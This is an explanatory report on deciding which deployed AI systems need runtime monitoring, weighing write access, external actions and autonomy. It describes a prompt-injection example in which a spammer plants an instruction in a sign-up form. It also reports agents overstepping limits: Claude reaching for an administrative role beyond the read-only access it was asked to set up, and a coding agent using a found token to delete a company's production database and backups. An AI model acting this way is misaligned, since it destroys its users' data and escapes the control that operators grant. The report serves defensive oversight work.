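# Which deployed AI systems need runtime monitoring: write access, external actions and autonomy as risk criteria

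## What runtime monitoring is and why not every system gets the same amount

Runtime monitoring means checking what an AI system does while it is in use, with software or people able to flag, stop or report an action. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that have tools and that choose and take actions over several steps. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a payment service. Many AI systems have no tools. A chatbot without tools only takes in and produces text, and anything that happens afterwards happens because a person read the text and acted on it.

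An organisation that runs several such systems has to decide how closely to monitor each one, because monitoring takes time and money and some systems can do much more damage than others. The decision depends mostly on three properties: what the system can change, whether its actions reach services and people outside the operator's control, and how long it acts between human checks.

### One request, two systems

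Suppose a small business owner asks a chatbot with no tools to "tidy up my customer list". She has to paste the list into the chat, and the chatbot replies with a cleaner version in which the phone numbers share one format and "Jon Smith" and "John Smith", listed at the same address, have been merged into one person. Her customer file is unchanged. If the two Smiths are father and son, the mistake appears only in the chat until she copies the new list into her file, so she has a chance to spot it first.

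Now she gives the same request to an agent with access to her customer database and her email account. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, passes the model her request and a list of the tools it may call. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with given inputs, such as "fetch every record in the customer table". The harness runs the call and adds the result, say 4,000 records, to the text the model works from. The model then produces the next call, perhaps a search for duplicates, and after that a call that merges 200 pairs and deletes the leftover records. Some customers have no phone number on file, so another call emails them to ask for one. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message instead of another call, telling the owner that her list is tidy.

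*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, describes the same cycle, in which the system infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the step after. Its unit of analysis is the whole configuration, S = (M, H, E, U), which consists of the model, the harness, the environment where the actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Considering the whole configuration is useful when deciding what to monitor, because the risk does not depend on the model alone. The review notes that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can have broad credentials. In the example, the chatbot and the agent could use the same model, but only the agent can delete a customer record.

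Nothing in the loop requires a person to check what the model does, either. The model may make forty tool calls between the owner's request and the closing message, and that message is the model's own account of them. Zhu and Cai count autonomy as "verifiable" only where evidence from outside that account can confirm success, rule-following and important side effects.

### How common action-taking tools have become

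*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Stein collected 177,436 agent tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that makes one or more tools available to any compatible agent. A language model sorted the tools into three categories. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify something outside the model by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human validators agreed with the labels 81% of the time.

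To estimate use, Stein took monthly downloads from two public software registries, NPM and PyPI, for the 3,854 servers that appeared there. The 65% is therefore a share of installations, and Stein did not observe whether agents ever called the installed tools. The method also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a popular package with many action tools has a large effect on the share. Stein attributes much of the rise to packages for controlling browsers and computers. The data exclude private tools and ready-made connectors inside products such as claude.ai. About 90% of the downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are piloting. One minor discrepancy is that a chart caption in AISI's own summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%.

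None of this casts doubt on the upward trend, which was steeper among tools from registered companies, rising from 21% to 71%. But the figure is weak evidence of how many deployed agents take actions, or how often. Nor can an operator use it to decide which agents to monitor, because "action" covers both an edit to a scratch file and an irreversible cryptocurrency transfer. Stein suggests that later work should separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequence.

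### What counts as runtime monitoring

In its simplest form, a monitor is a second loop that runs beside the agent's. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one that adds the agent's latest event to a trace (the running record of everything so far) and tests the trace against each safety rule. If the agent has broken a rule, the monitor pauses it, rolls the action back or escalates to a person. If the evidence is inconclusive, the monitor records that in a counter and continues. The monitor needs the trace because some rules apply to a series of events. For example, a rule might allow at most fifty deletions from the customer list without a person's agreement, and the monitor couldn't tell from the latest deletion alone whether the agent had passed that limit.

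According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor should look for mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. The agent that merged father and son made its mistake while acting within its permissions, so a monitor that looks only for unauthorised actions would miss it.

Runtime monitoring, which tracks a system's behaviour as it happens, is easy to confuse with several related practices. One is testing before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three reasons why such testing is not enough: developers mostly test in controlled settings, the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary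 use. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that systems adapt after release, so test results can become outdated. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly than this report does, for any measurement of a system after release, including field studies.

Plain logging is another. A log of the forty tool calls neither prevents the deletion of customer records nor restores them. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes logging and tracing tools as inherently retrospective, since they collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent while it runs. Logging becomes a slow form of monitoring, after-the-fact review, only when someone reads the log and can report what went wrong.

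Access control determines who may run which operation. The owner's agent needs permission to delete records because tidying a list involves deleting some, but that permission also lets it delete the wrong ones. The problem gets worse over time because, as *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, a permission can stay active after the decision behind it has become invalid, for instance when the facts of the case have changed since someone approved it.

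Human approval, where a person must approve an action before it runs, is the control closest to runtime monitoring, and a monitor may well trigger a request for it. But requiring approval for every action can remove the benefit of delegating. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews each action properly, she is back to making every decision herself.

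Some monitors only observe, while others can also hold an action back. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses the term "runtime enforcement" for mechanisms that control whether an operation goes ahead. A check that must pass before an action runs is a blocking check. Commercial products tend to combine these functions. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), the security company Sysdig sells a product that compares each action with company policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for the user's approval, and keeps a record for audits.

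Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is needed to catch failures nobody predicted, because constraints on an agent assume that someone can predict the failures. They are replying to people who reject monitoring altogether and would instead confine agents to sealed-off environments and limit their capabilities. Their argument seems right as far as it goes, but a constraint often takes fewer resources where it fits. For example, an agent that cannot delete records needs no monitor for deletions. Baum and colleagues also want to move effort away from live supervision, towards rules that a person writes beforehand and refines after inspecting the results. Their scheme still needs some runtime monitoring, because it uses tripwires and uncertainty thresholds to call in a human partway through a task.

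### Who can watch, and what they can see

A model's developer can see things nobody else can, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models covers an agent's reasoning, its tool use and patterns in the model's internal activity. But the developer usually lacks context. It may see a call that merges two records under the name Smith, but it cannot tell that they belong to different people. Rao and colleagues relay the broader complaint that developers do not know how customers are using their models unless the deploying organisation monitors that use and reports back.

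The deploying organisation, here the business or whoever runs its software, can monitor its own machines, recording which tools the agent calls, with what inputs and against what targets, and which processes then run. The process records matter because an agent's own log can leave out much of what happens. Sysdig says its early data show about seven operating-system processes for every action an agent logs, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. The deploying organisation normally cannot inspect the model's internals, and its own software may not provide adequate records either. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records enterprises need.

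The user sees the conversation, any approval prompts, and the state of her own files afterwards. She is often the best judge of whether the agent did what she meant, since she knows the Smiths. If it didn't, she is likely to be the last to find out, and only if she checks.

These views do not automatically combine into a full picture. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, Rao and colleagues note, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Within a single company, it can be unclear which team is responsible for monitoring. In a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering respondents, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. Cisco sells monitoring software through its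 Splunk business. In practice, the deploying organisation is best placed to decide how much monitoring a system gets, because it usually chooses the tools and grants the credentials.

### Why someone has to choose

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank to explain why watching every system equally closely fails. The bank's agents take on new clients, verifying identities and pulling credit histories. If the bank records every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing the records becomes impractically expensive. A second AI system that looks for failures as they happen needs its own computing power. Someone who knows banking then has to judge each flagged case, since telling a defensible decision from a discriminatory one takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can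 cost about as much as running the agents.

Blocking checks also make the agent wait. Baum and colleagues describe monitoring as the part of a supervisor's job that is hardest to do well over time, because supervisors get used to anomalies and become less vigilant. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, since a full record of what the tidying agent read is effectively a second copy of the customer list, which someone also has to protect.

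Operators ration monitoring whether or not they have a policy for it. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets currently determine how much monitoring each system gets, and they want the risk of each deployment to determine it instead. Three criteria for assessing that risk are write access, external actions and autonomy.

Write access is permission to create, change or delete something that lasts beyond the conversation. It determines what the system could change, perhaps irreversibly. For example, an agent needs write access to a database to merge duplicate records, but not to list suspected duplicates.

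An external action affects a service, system or person outside the operator's control, so others may bear the consequences of a mistake. The owner of a database can restore it from a backup, but she cannot take back an email that 300 customers have read.

Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, between points when a person can check it. It determines how much can go wrong before anyone could notice. A wrong merge that the owner sees within a minute is a nuisance, but if the system repeats the error every night for a month, she may be unable to work out which records were right.

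The criteria can vary separately. Zhu and Cai treat three roughly parallel dimensions as independent: delegated authority, environmental coupling and temporal persistence. According to Stein, autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has. The same coding agent can stop for permission at each step or run through many steps from a single prompt. The owner's agent meets all three criteria if it runs unattended every night, deletes records and writes to customers, but none of them if she sets the same model to propose merges and wait for her answer.

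## Why a chatbot without tools carries lower risk, and where that stops being true

A chatbot without tools is usually considered safer because a person decides whether to act on its output. When the business owner sets her model to propose merges and wait for an answer, for example, a person can catch a bad merge before it changes her customer records. This reasoning holds for many mistakes, but it depends on conditions that ordinary use can break, and it does little to address harms that come from the text itself.

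### The argument from the human go-between

When a chatbot without tools makes a mistake, the mistake stays in the chat until the user acts on it, which gives the user a chance to notice it first. The user also controls how quickly changes are made. A person might work through a few dozen changes in an afternoon, while an agent could make the same changes in a minute and keep going.

The chatbot also lacks credentials, the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that other services accept, so it cannot open the owner's database or her email account even if it malfunctions. Attackers gain less from it for the same reason. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a spammer enters an instruction in the name field of the owner's sign-up form, telling the system to email him the whole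 customer list. If she pastes the list into a chatbot, the chatbot may try to comply, but it cannot send email, and she sees an odd reply. An agent connected to her email account could send the list.

Suppose a chatbot and an agent make the same mistake. The owner wants to clear out inactive customers, and both systems conclude that she should delete every record with an empty "last order" field. But the field is also empty for customers who order by phone, because she keeps their orders in a separate ledger. If the chatbot gives her this advice, she opens the database, filters for the empty field and gets 900 names. She recognises her biggest phone customer near the top and stops. The agent could filter and delete the records in two tool calls, then tell her that it had removed 900 inactive customers. She might not discover the mistake until one of them rang to ask about an order.

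Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* draws the same contrast between listing the wrong restaurants and booking a table at one of them. In its framework for deciding where real-time failure detection is most necessary, Partnership on AI lists summarising content as low-stakes and deleting data as irreversible. A delete tool alone would therefore strengthen the case for monitoring the owner's model.

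### Where the go-between stops helping

The argument depends on the person reading and understanding what she is about to do. Suppose the chatbot gives the owner a line of SQL, the language many databases use for commands. If she can't read it and pastes it into her database program, the 900 records disappear just as they would have with the agent. The result could even be worse, because the command runs with her permissions, and she may have full control of a database to which she would have given an agent only limited access. A chance to check a command is also little guarantee of safety, since people approve dangerous commands even when an agent stops to ask them.

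The limit on speed and number applies to each user separately, so a low risk per conversation can add up to a lot of harm across many conversations. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to 100,000 business owners and one in a hundred follows it without checking, 1,000 of them lose database records. Each owner still damages only her own records, and early complaints may reach the developer before most of the others act.

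Sometimes no person reads the output. A developer might write a script that runs each of the chatbot's replies against the database overnight. The model is the same and still has no tools of its own, but the system is no longer a tool-less chatbot, because its text goes to a program. Less obvious versions are easy to build by accident, such as a help desk that closes a customer's case whenever the reply contains the word "resolved". An operator who wants to treat a system as tool-less therefore has to trace where its text goes, including any software connected later.

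If the chat window automatically loads links or images in a reply, even a chatbot without tools has a hidden way to send information out, because the request for them can carry that information to an outside server.

Anything a user types into a chatbot can still leak, even if the chatbot has no credentials. The owner began by pasting in her whole customer list. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a scheme for classifying AI systems, puts ChatGPT and Claude in a category of assistants for individual use and names data leakage as their primary risk, because sensitive data can leave the university through prompts and attachments. A monitor for this risk has to check what users send to the model, because a record of tool calls would not include it.

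Prompt injection also remains possible without tools. Hidden instructions in a pasted document can change the chatbot's reply, for example by adding a fraudulent link or a harmful command. The attack then succeeds only if the user clicks the link or runs the command, so the protection depends on how carefully the user checks the reply.

### Action risk and content risk

All of these cases involve action risk, the risk that a system changes, sends or spends something it should not, either directly or through someone who carries out its instructions without reading them. Content risk is the risk that the text itself harms its reader or helps the reader harm someone else. The argument that a human go-between lowers risk applies only to action risk, because it relies on the reader to stop mistakes. A reader whom the text misleads or upsets may not notice anything to stop, and a reader who wants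 help building a weapon has no wish to stop it.

A chatbot without tools carries lower risk in a limited sense. If it only shows text to someone who reads it and can judge it, it is less likely than the same model with tools to cause a wrong or unauthorised action, and any wrong actions will accumulate more slowly. This comparison does not cover how persuasive, dangerous or upsetting the text may be. It also holds only for the same model, and a highly capable chatbot might well be more dangerous than a simple agent whose only tool renames photos.

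Partnership on AI's framework is consistent with this distinction, although it lists creating "user-facing content", such as bios, resumes and websites, as a low-stakes activity. Its high-stakes list includes tasks in contexts that affect someone's health, safety or wellbeing, and a chatbot can perform such a task through conversation alone.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how persuasive text conversations can be. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

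The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers moved it 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person relative to the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by about 7 pence.

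In these conversations, the AI's speed seems to have helped it persuade, and participants caught few of its errors. Both findings bear on the go-between argument that a person who carries out a chatbot's advice slows it down and may catch its errors. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training with a coaching tool built around the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

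These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the donation experiment put only £1 at stake.

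The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, which the operator of a recipe chatbot would have no reason to do. Their findings therefore apply more to chatbots deployed to campaign or raise funds than to chatbots in general. An operator deciding what to monitor can judge this risk better from the chatbot's purpose than from its list of tools. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems.

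### Dangerous technical help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

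The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the group with AI did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the researchers calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

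A human go-between limited the models' influence here, though in a different way from the owner and her database. The models could affect the experiment only through people who were new to the work. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants' own lack of skill held them back, but it would not limit a trained person with bad intentions.

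The trial may overstate what a beginner could do in practice, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one process. It may also understate what AI can contribute, because participants used mid-2025 models and had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

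### Monitoring by topic and by user

An operator who ranks systems only by their permissions will miss both of these risks. Content monitoring means checking the conversation itself, and the operator has to choose what to look for based on which topics could come up and who will use the system.

Requests about biological weapons need monitoring whether or not the model has tools. Developers can run safety classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and replies for dangerous material and can block it. A classifier for biological weapons should respond to a request for help producing a dangerous virus and ignore a request to merge duplicate customer records. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues ran without safety classifiers. That was reasonable for supervised participants in an approved study, but developers should watch much more closely when an anonymous user asks the same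 questions.

With companion chatbots, the main concern is harm to the user. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The harm they describe required no tool call, so a monitor that checked only actions would not have flagged it.

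California already had a law on such systems when Raine's parents campaigned for a stricter one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The definition does not depend on a system's tools or permissions.

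Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators can't make these referrals without detecting such thoughts in users' messages, so the law in effect requires them to monitor conversations at runtime. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying any users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

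Governor Gavin Newsom signed the stricter law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, keeps the self-harm protocol and the requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise believe it is human. A much longer list replaces the earlier law's special duties towards users the operator knows to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break.

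Under the new rules, operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If an operator concludes that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would put the child at serious risk, or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using excessive flattery. A monitor would struggle to detect some of this from a single message. A pattern of flattery, for example, appears only over a longer stretch of conversation, so the monitor would have to track earlier messages, just as it would have to keep a running count to enforce a limit on deletions.

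Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements apply only from July 1, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The enacted text gives no later date for removing the old duties towards minors, so those duties appear to lapse six months before most of their replacements begin. The general self-harm protocol still applies during those months.

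Stanford University's scheme also classifies systems partly by audience. An internal research chatbot that can only read and summarise low-risk data falls into the lowest risk tier, which mainly requires a checklist, basic user awareness and reassessment when the system changes. A chatbot that answers questions from prospective students falls into a separate category for systems that deal with outsiders. That category requires content filtering, continuous monitoring and a named person on call for incidents, even if the chatbot can only answer questions. The highest tier includes student admissions screening, since a system without tools can still influence decisions about people.

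Giving such a chatbot tools would add action risk without removing any content risk. If the university lets it book campus visits, someone has to monitor the bookings as well as the answers.

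## Write access: what the system is able to change

Write access is permission to make lasting changes, which can range from adding a note to a customer's file to wiping the server that stores it. An operator deciding how closely to monitor a system therefore needs to know what kinds of changes it can make, what its credentials actually allow, and how easily someone could undo the result.

### From reading to changing permissions

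If the business owner's agent can only read her customer database, it can list suspected duplicates but can't change the records. It can still give her a wrong answer or show information to someone who shouldn't see it.

Permission to create records adds the risk of false or unwanted entries. If an agent adds 300 customers who are already on the list, the original records survive, and the owner can repair the damage by removing the duplicates, provided she can identify them. Creating things can also cost money, as when an agent starts fifty cloud servers.

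Editing puts existing information at risk. When the agent writes a new phone number over an old one, the old number is lost unless a copy exists. A wrong edit can be harder to spot than a missing record, because the customer is still on the list and the wrong number looks plausible.

Deleting a record often also removes whatever depends on it, such as a customer's order history. In practice, permission to delete is a small step up from permission to edit, since an agent that can edit a record can usually blank out every field. Some software also grants the two together. According to Anthropic's documentation, the acceptEdits mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, also lets the agent delete and move files in its working folder without asking.

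Permission to run code is a bigger increase in access. If an agent has only narrow tools, its operator can list in advance most of what it might do, because each tool does one job. An agent with a shell or an interpreter (a program that runs code in a language such as Python) can write its own program to do anything its account can do, including things nobody gave it a tool for.

Permission to change permissions is at the top of the scale. An agent that has it can give itself or another program any other permission, and the new access may remain after the task is over. The agent may also be able to switch off logging or the monitor itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, which is at the bottom of the scale. Claude tried to use a role that would have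 granted full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

The order is reliable only when the permissions apply to the same thing. Running code on an empty test machine may be much less dangerous than editing the bank details on a supplier's invoice, so an operator also has to check which files, databases and accounts each permission covers.

### Effective permissions

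A system's effective permissions are everything it can do with its tools and credentials, regardless of what its settings were meant to allow. They often differ greatly from the intended permissions.

Allow-rules in Claude Code can give the agent more write access than the user intended. In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs most shell commands, but a user who gets tired of answering can write a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. A rule for the command that lists the files in a folder allows little. A rule for any Python command allows much more than it appears to, because a Python program can delete files, connect to the internet and start other programs. A user who writes that rule has approved in advance everything her account can do, including deleting her project folder, even if she would never approve a command to delete it.

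Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow-rule for the shell. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had given the agent almost free use of the shell, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-makers, about 24% of active users had given the agent that much access. Even the lower figure is high for a permission that removes most of the limits below it. Anthropic published the numbers while announcing an automated replacement for manual approval, so it had a reason to stress the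 weaknesses of the old settings. The numbers don't show how often an agent used a broad rule to do damage.

Making an agent ask before it acts gives a person a chance to refuse, but it doesn't reduce the agent's effective permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a permission mode controls whether Claude Code asks before an action, while a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) controls what the action can reach once it runs.

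Credentials can turn an agent's read access into write access without any change to its settings. For example, if the agent can read a file that contains a database password, it effectively has whatever access the password gives, even if nobody connected it to the database.

Tools can also have more power than their names suggest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites research showing that servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often run with broad access to their host computer. A tool presented as a calendar reader might therefore run inside a program that could change any of the user's files.

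To work out an agent's effective permissions, an operator has to start from the account it runs under, find every file and credential that account can read, and check with each outside service what each credential permits. This shows what the agent could do, which is more than its user wants it to do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they decide what to permit. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, the business owner's agent was allowed to merge the father and son, but she never intended it to.

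### Why a tool's own label is weak evidence

An operator might try to save some of this work by reading the labels on an agent's tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server's developer attach four optional yes-or-no hints to each tool. A March blog post by the protocol's maintainers (2026) explains what the hints mean and what the client, the program that connects the agent to the server, should assume when a hint is missing.

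| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may do more than add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool can deal with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call may do further damage, and that the tool reaches the outside world. The Model Context Protocol's developer reference documentation gives the same defaults for the idempotent and open-world hints.

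Even accurate hints leave out much of what an operator needs, including how much a tool can change and whether anyone could undo it. A tool that overwrites one phone number and a tool that wipes an entire disk can both carry the destructive label. "Idempotent" is also easy to misread as "safe". Deleting customer number 512 is idempotent because a second attempt has nothing left to delete, but the first still removes the customer.

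The labels can also be wrong. A malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, or an honest one can add a feature and forget to update the label. The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, therefore requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time, so labels that an operator checked at installation may not cover the tools an agent has a month later.

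Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Part of the answer is that a client can reasonably act on a label that calls a tool destructive, because a developer has little to gain from applying it falsely. A "read-only" label is less reliable, since a dishonest developer can use a false one to get a tool past a confirmation prompt.

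Many users and clients trust the label anyway. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that most clients treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for the company's MCP tools, describes tools with the read-only label as "safe to auto-approve". That may well be true, but a customer who follows this advice is relying on Outreach to have labeled its tools correctly.

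Tool labels are more useful when a company runs its own servers and can compare each label with the code. Otherwise, an operator who needs a tool to be read-only should give it a credential that can only read. The database will then reject any write, even if the label is wrong.

### How easily someone can undo a change

Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action. Two uses of the same permission can carry very different risks because one is harder to reverse. Anthropic graded harmful actions in Claude Code sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database, the live database that a business and its customers depend on, scored 7. Leaking a company's entire source code, which no one can undo, scored 10.

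Developers usually keep code in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by a version-control program such as Git. If a developer commits her work (saves it to that history) before the agent starts, she can see which lines the agent changed and restore the old ones in seconds. But one common Git command, `git reset --hard`, discards uncommitted changes, and the history contains no copy of them, so an operator can't assume that everything in a repository is recoverable. Anthropic now gives its automated checker the repository's current state before such a command runs, so that its assessment can include what would be lost.

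A production database often has no comparable history, and its owner has to rely on backups. Suppose the business owner's database makes a backup at 2 a.m. and her agent deletes the customer table at 5 p.m. If she restores the backup, she loses fifteen hours of new customers and orders. If the agent instead corrupts a few hundred records and she finds out three days later, she has to either restore a backup from before the corruption and lose three days of good data, or compare that backup with the current database and repair the records by hand.

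Undoing a change may not undo its effects. If an agent sets a product's price too high, someone can quickly correct it but must still find and refund the customers who overpaid. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. He advises organisations to track what changed, when, which agent changed it, and who relied on it afterwards.

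Operators can make an action more reversible by staging it, which means having the agent prepare a change without putting it into effect. A coding agent can submit its edits as a proposal that a person reviews before adding them to the main copy. A database tool can use soft deletion, which hides a record for a set period before erasing it. People can then catch a mistake, but only if they look before the period ends. If deletions become final after 48 hours, a weekly review comes too late for most of them.

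All of these protections depend on the agent's effective permissions. A backup offers little protection from an agent that can delete the backup too.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. The cloud company Railway hosted the database.

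Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent had found on disk a long-lived access token, which works like a password. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But the token worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, including deleting storage volumes. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company didn't know this and would never have stored the token if it had.

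A single API call deleted the volume that held the database, along with its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the newest backup PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been reversed within 48 hours, but the API call took effect immediately. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

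PocketOS discovered the loss quickly, and Crane says Railway knew about it within ten minutes. But PocketOS couldn't restore the data at that point because it had no recent copy of its own. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS staff rebuilt what they could by hand. The OECD's entry, which includes an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back, so the loss seems to have been temporary. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

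Crane put more blame on the systems around the model than on the model's own decisions. Abdelwahab points out that the API had always run any command that came with a valid token, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Both agree that the agent had a working token and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, with no way for the customer to undo it.

An operator who assessed this agent by its assignment would have rated its risk fairly low, because a mistake in a test environment should not affect customers. But its effective permissions allowed it to irreversibly delete the live database and its backups. Even a prompt review of the agent's log would have come too late. A blocking check could have stopped the call before it ran. A token that worked only for web domains could also have stopped it, without any monitoring, but Railway's customers couldn't protect themselves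 that way if they didn't know how much their tokens allowed.

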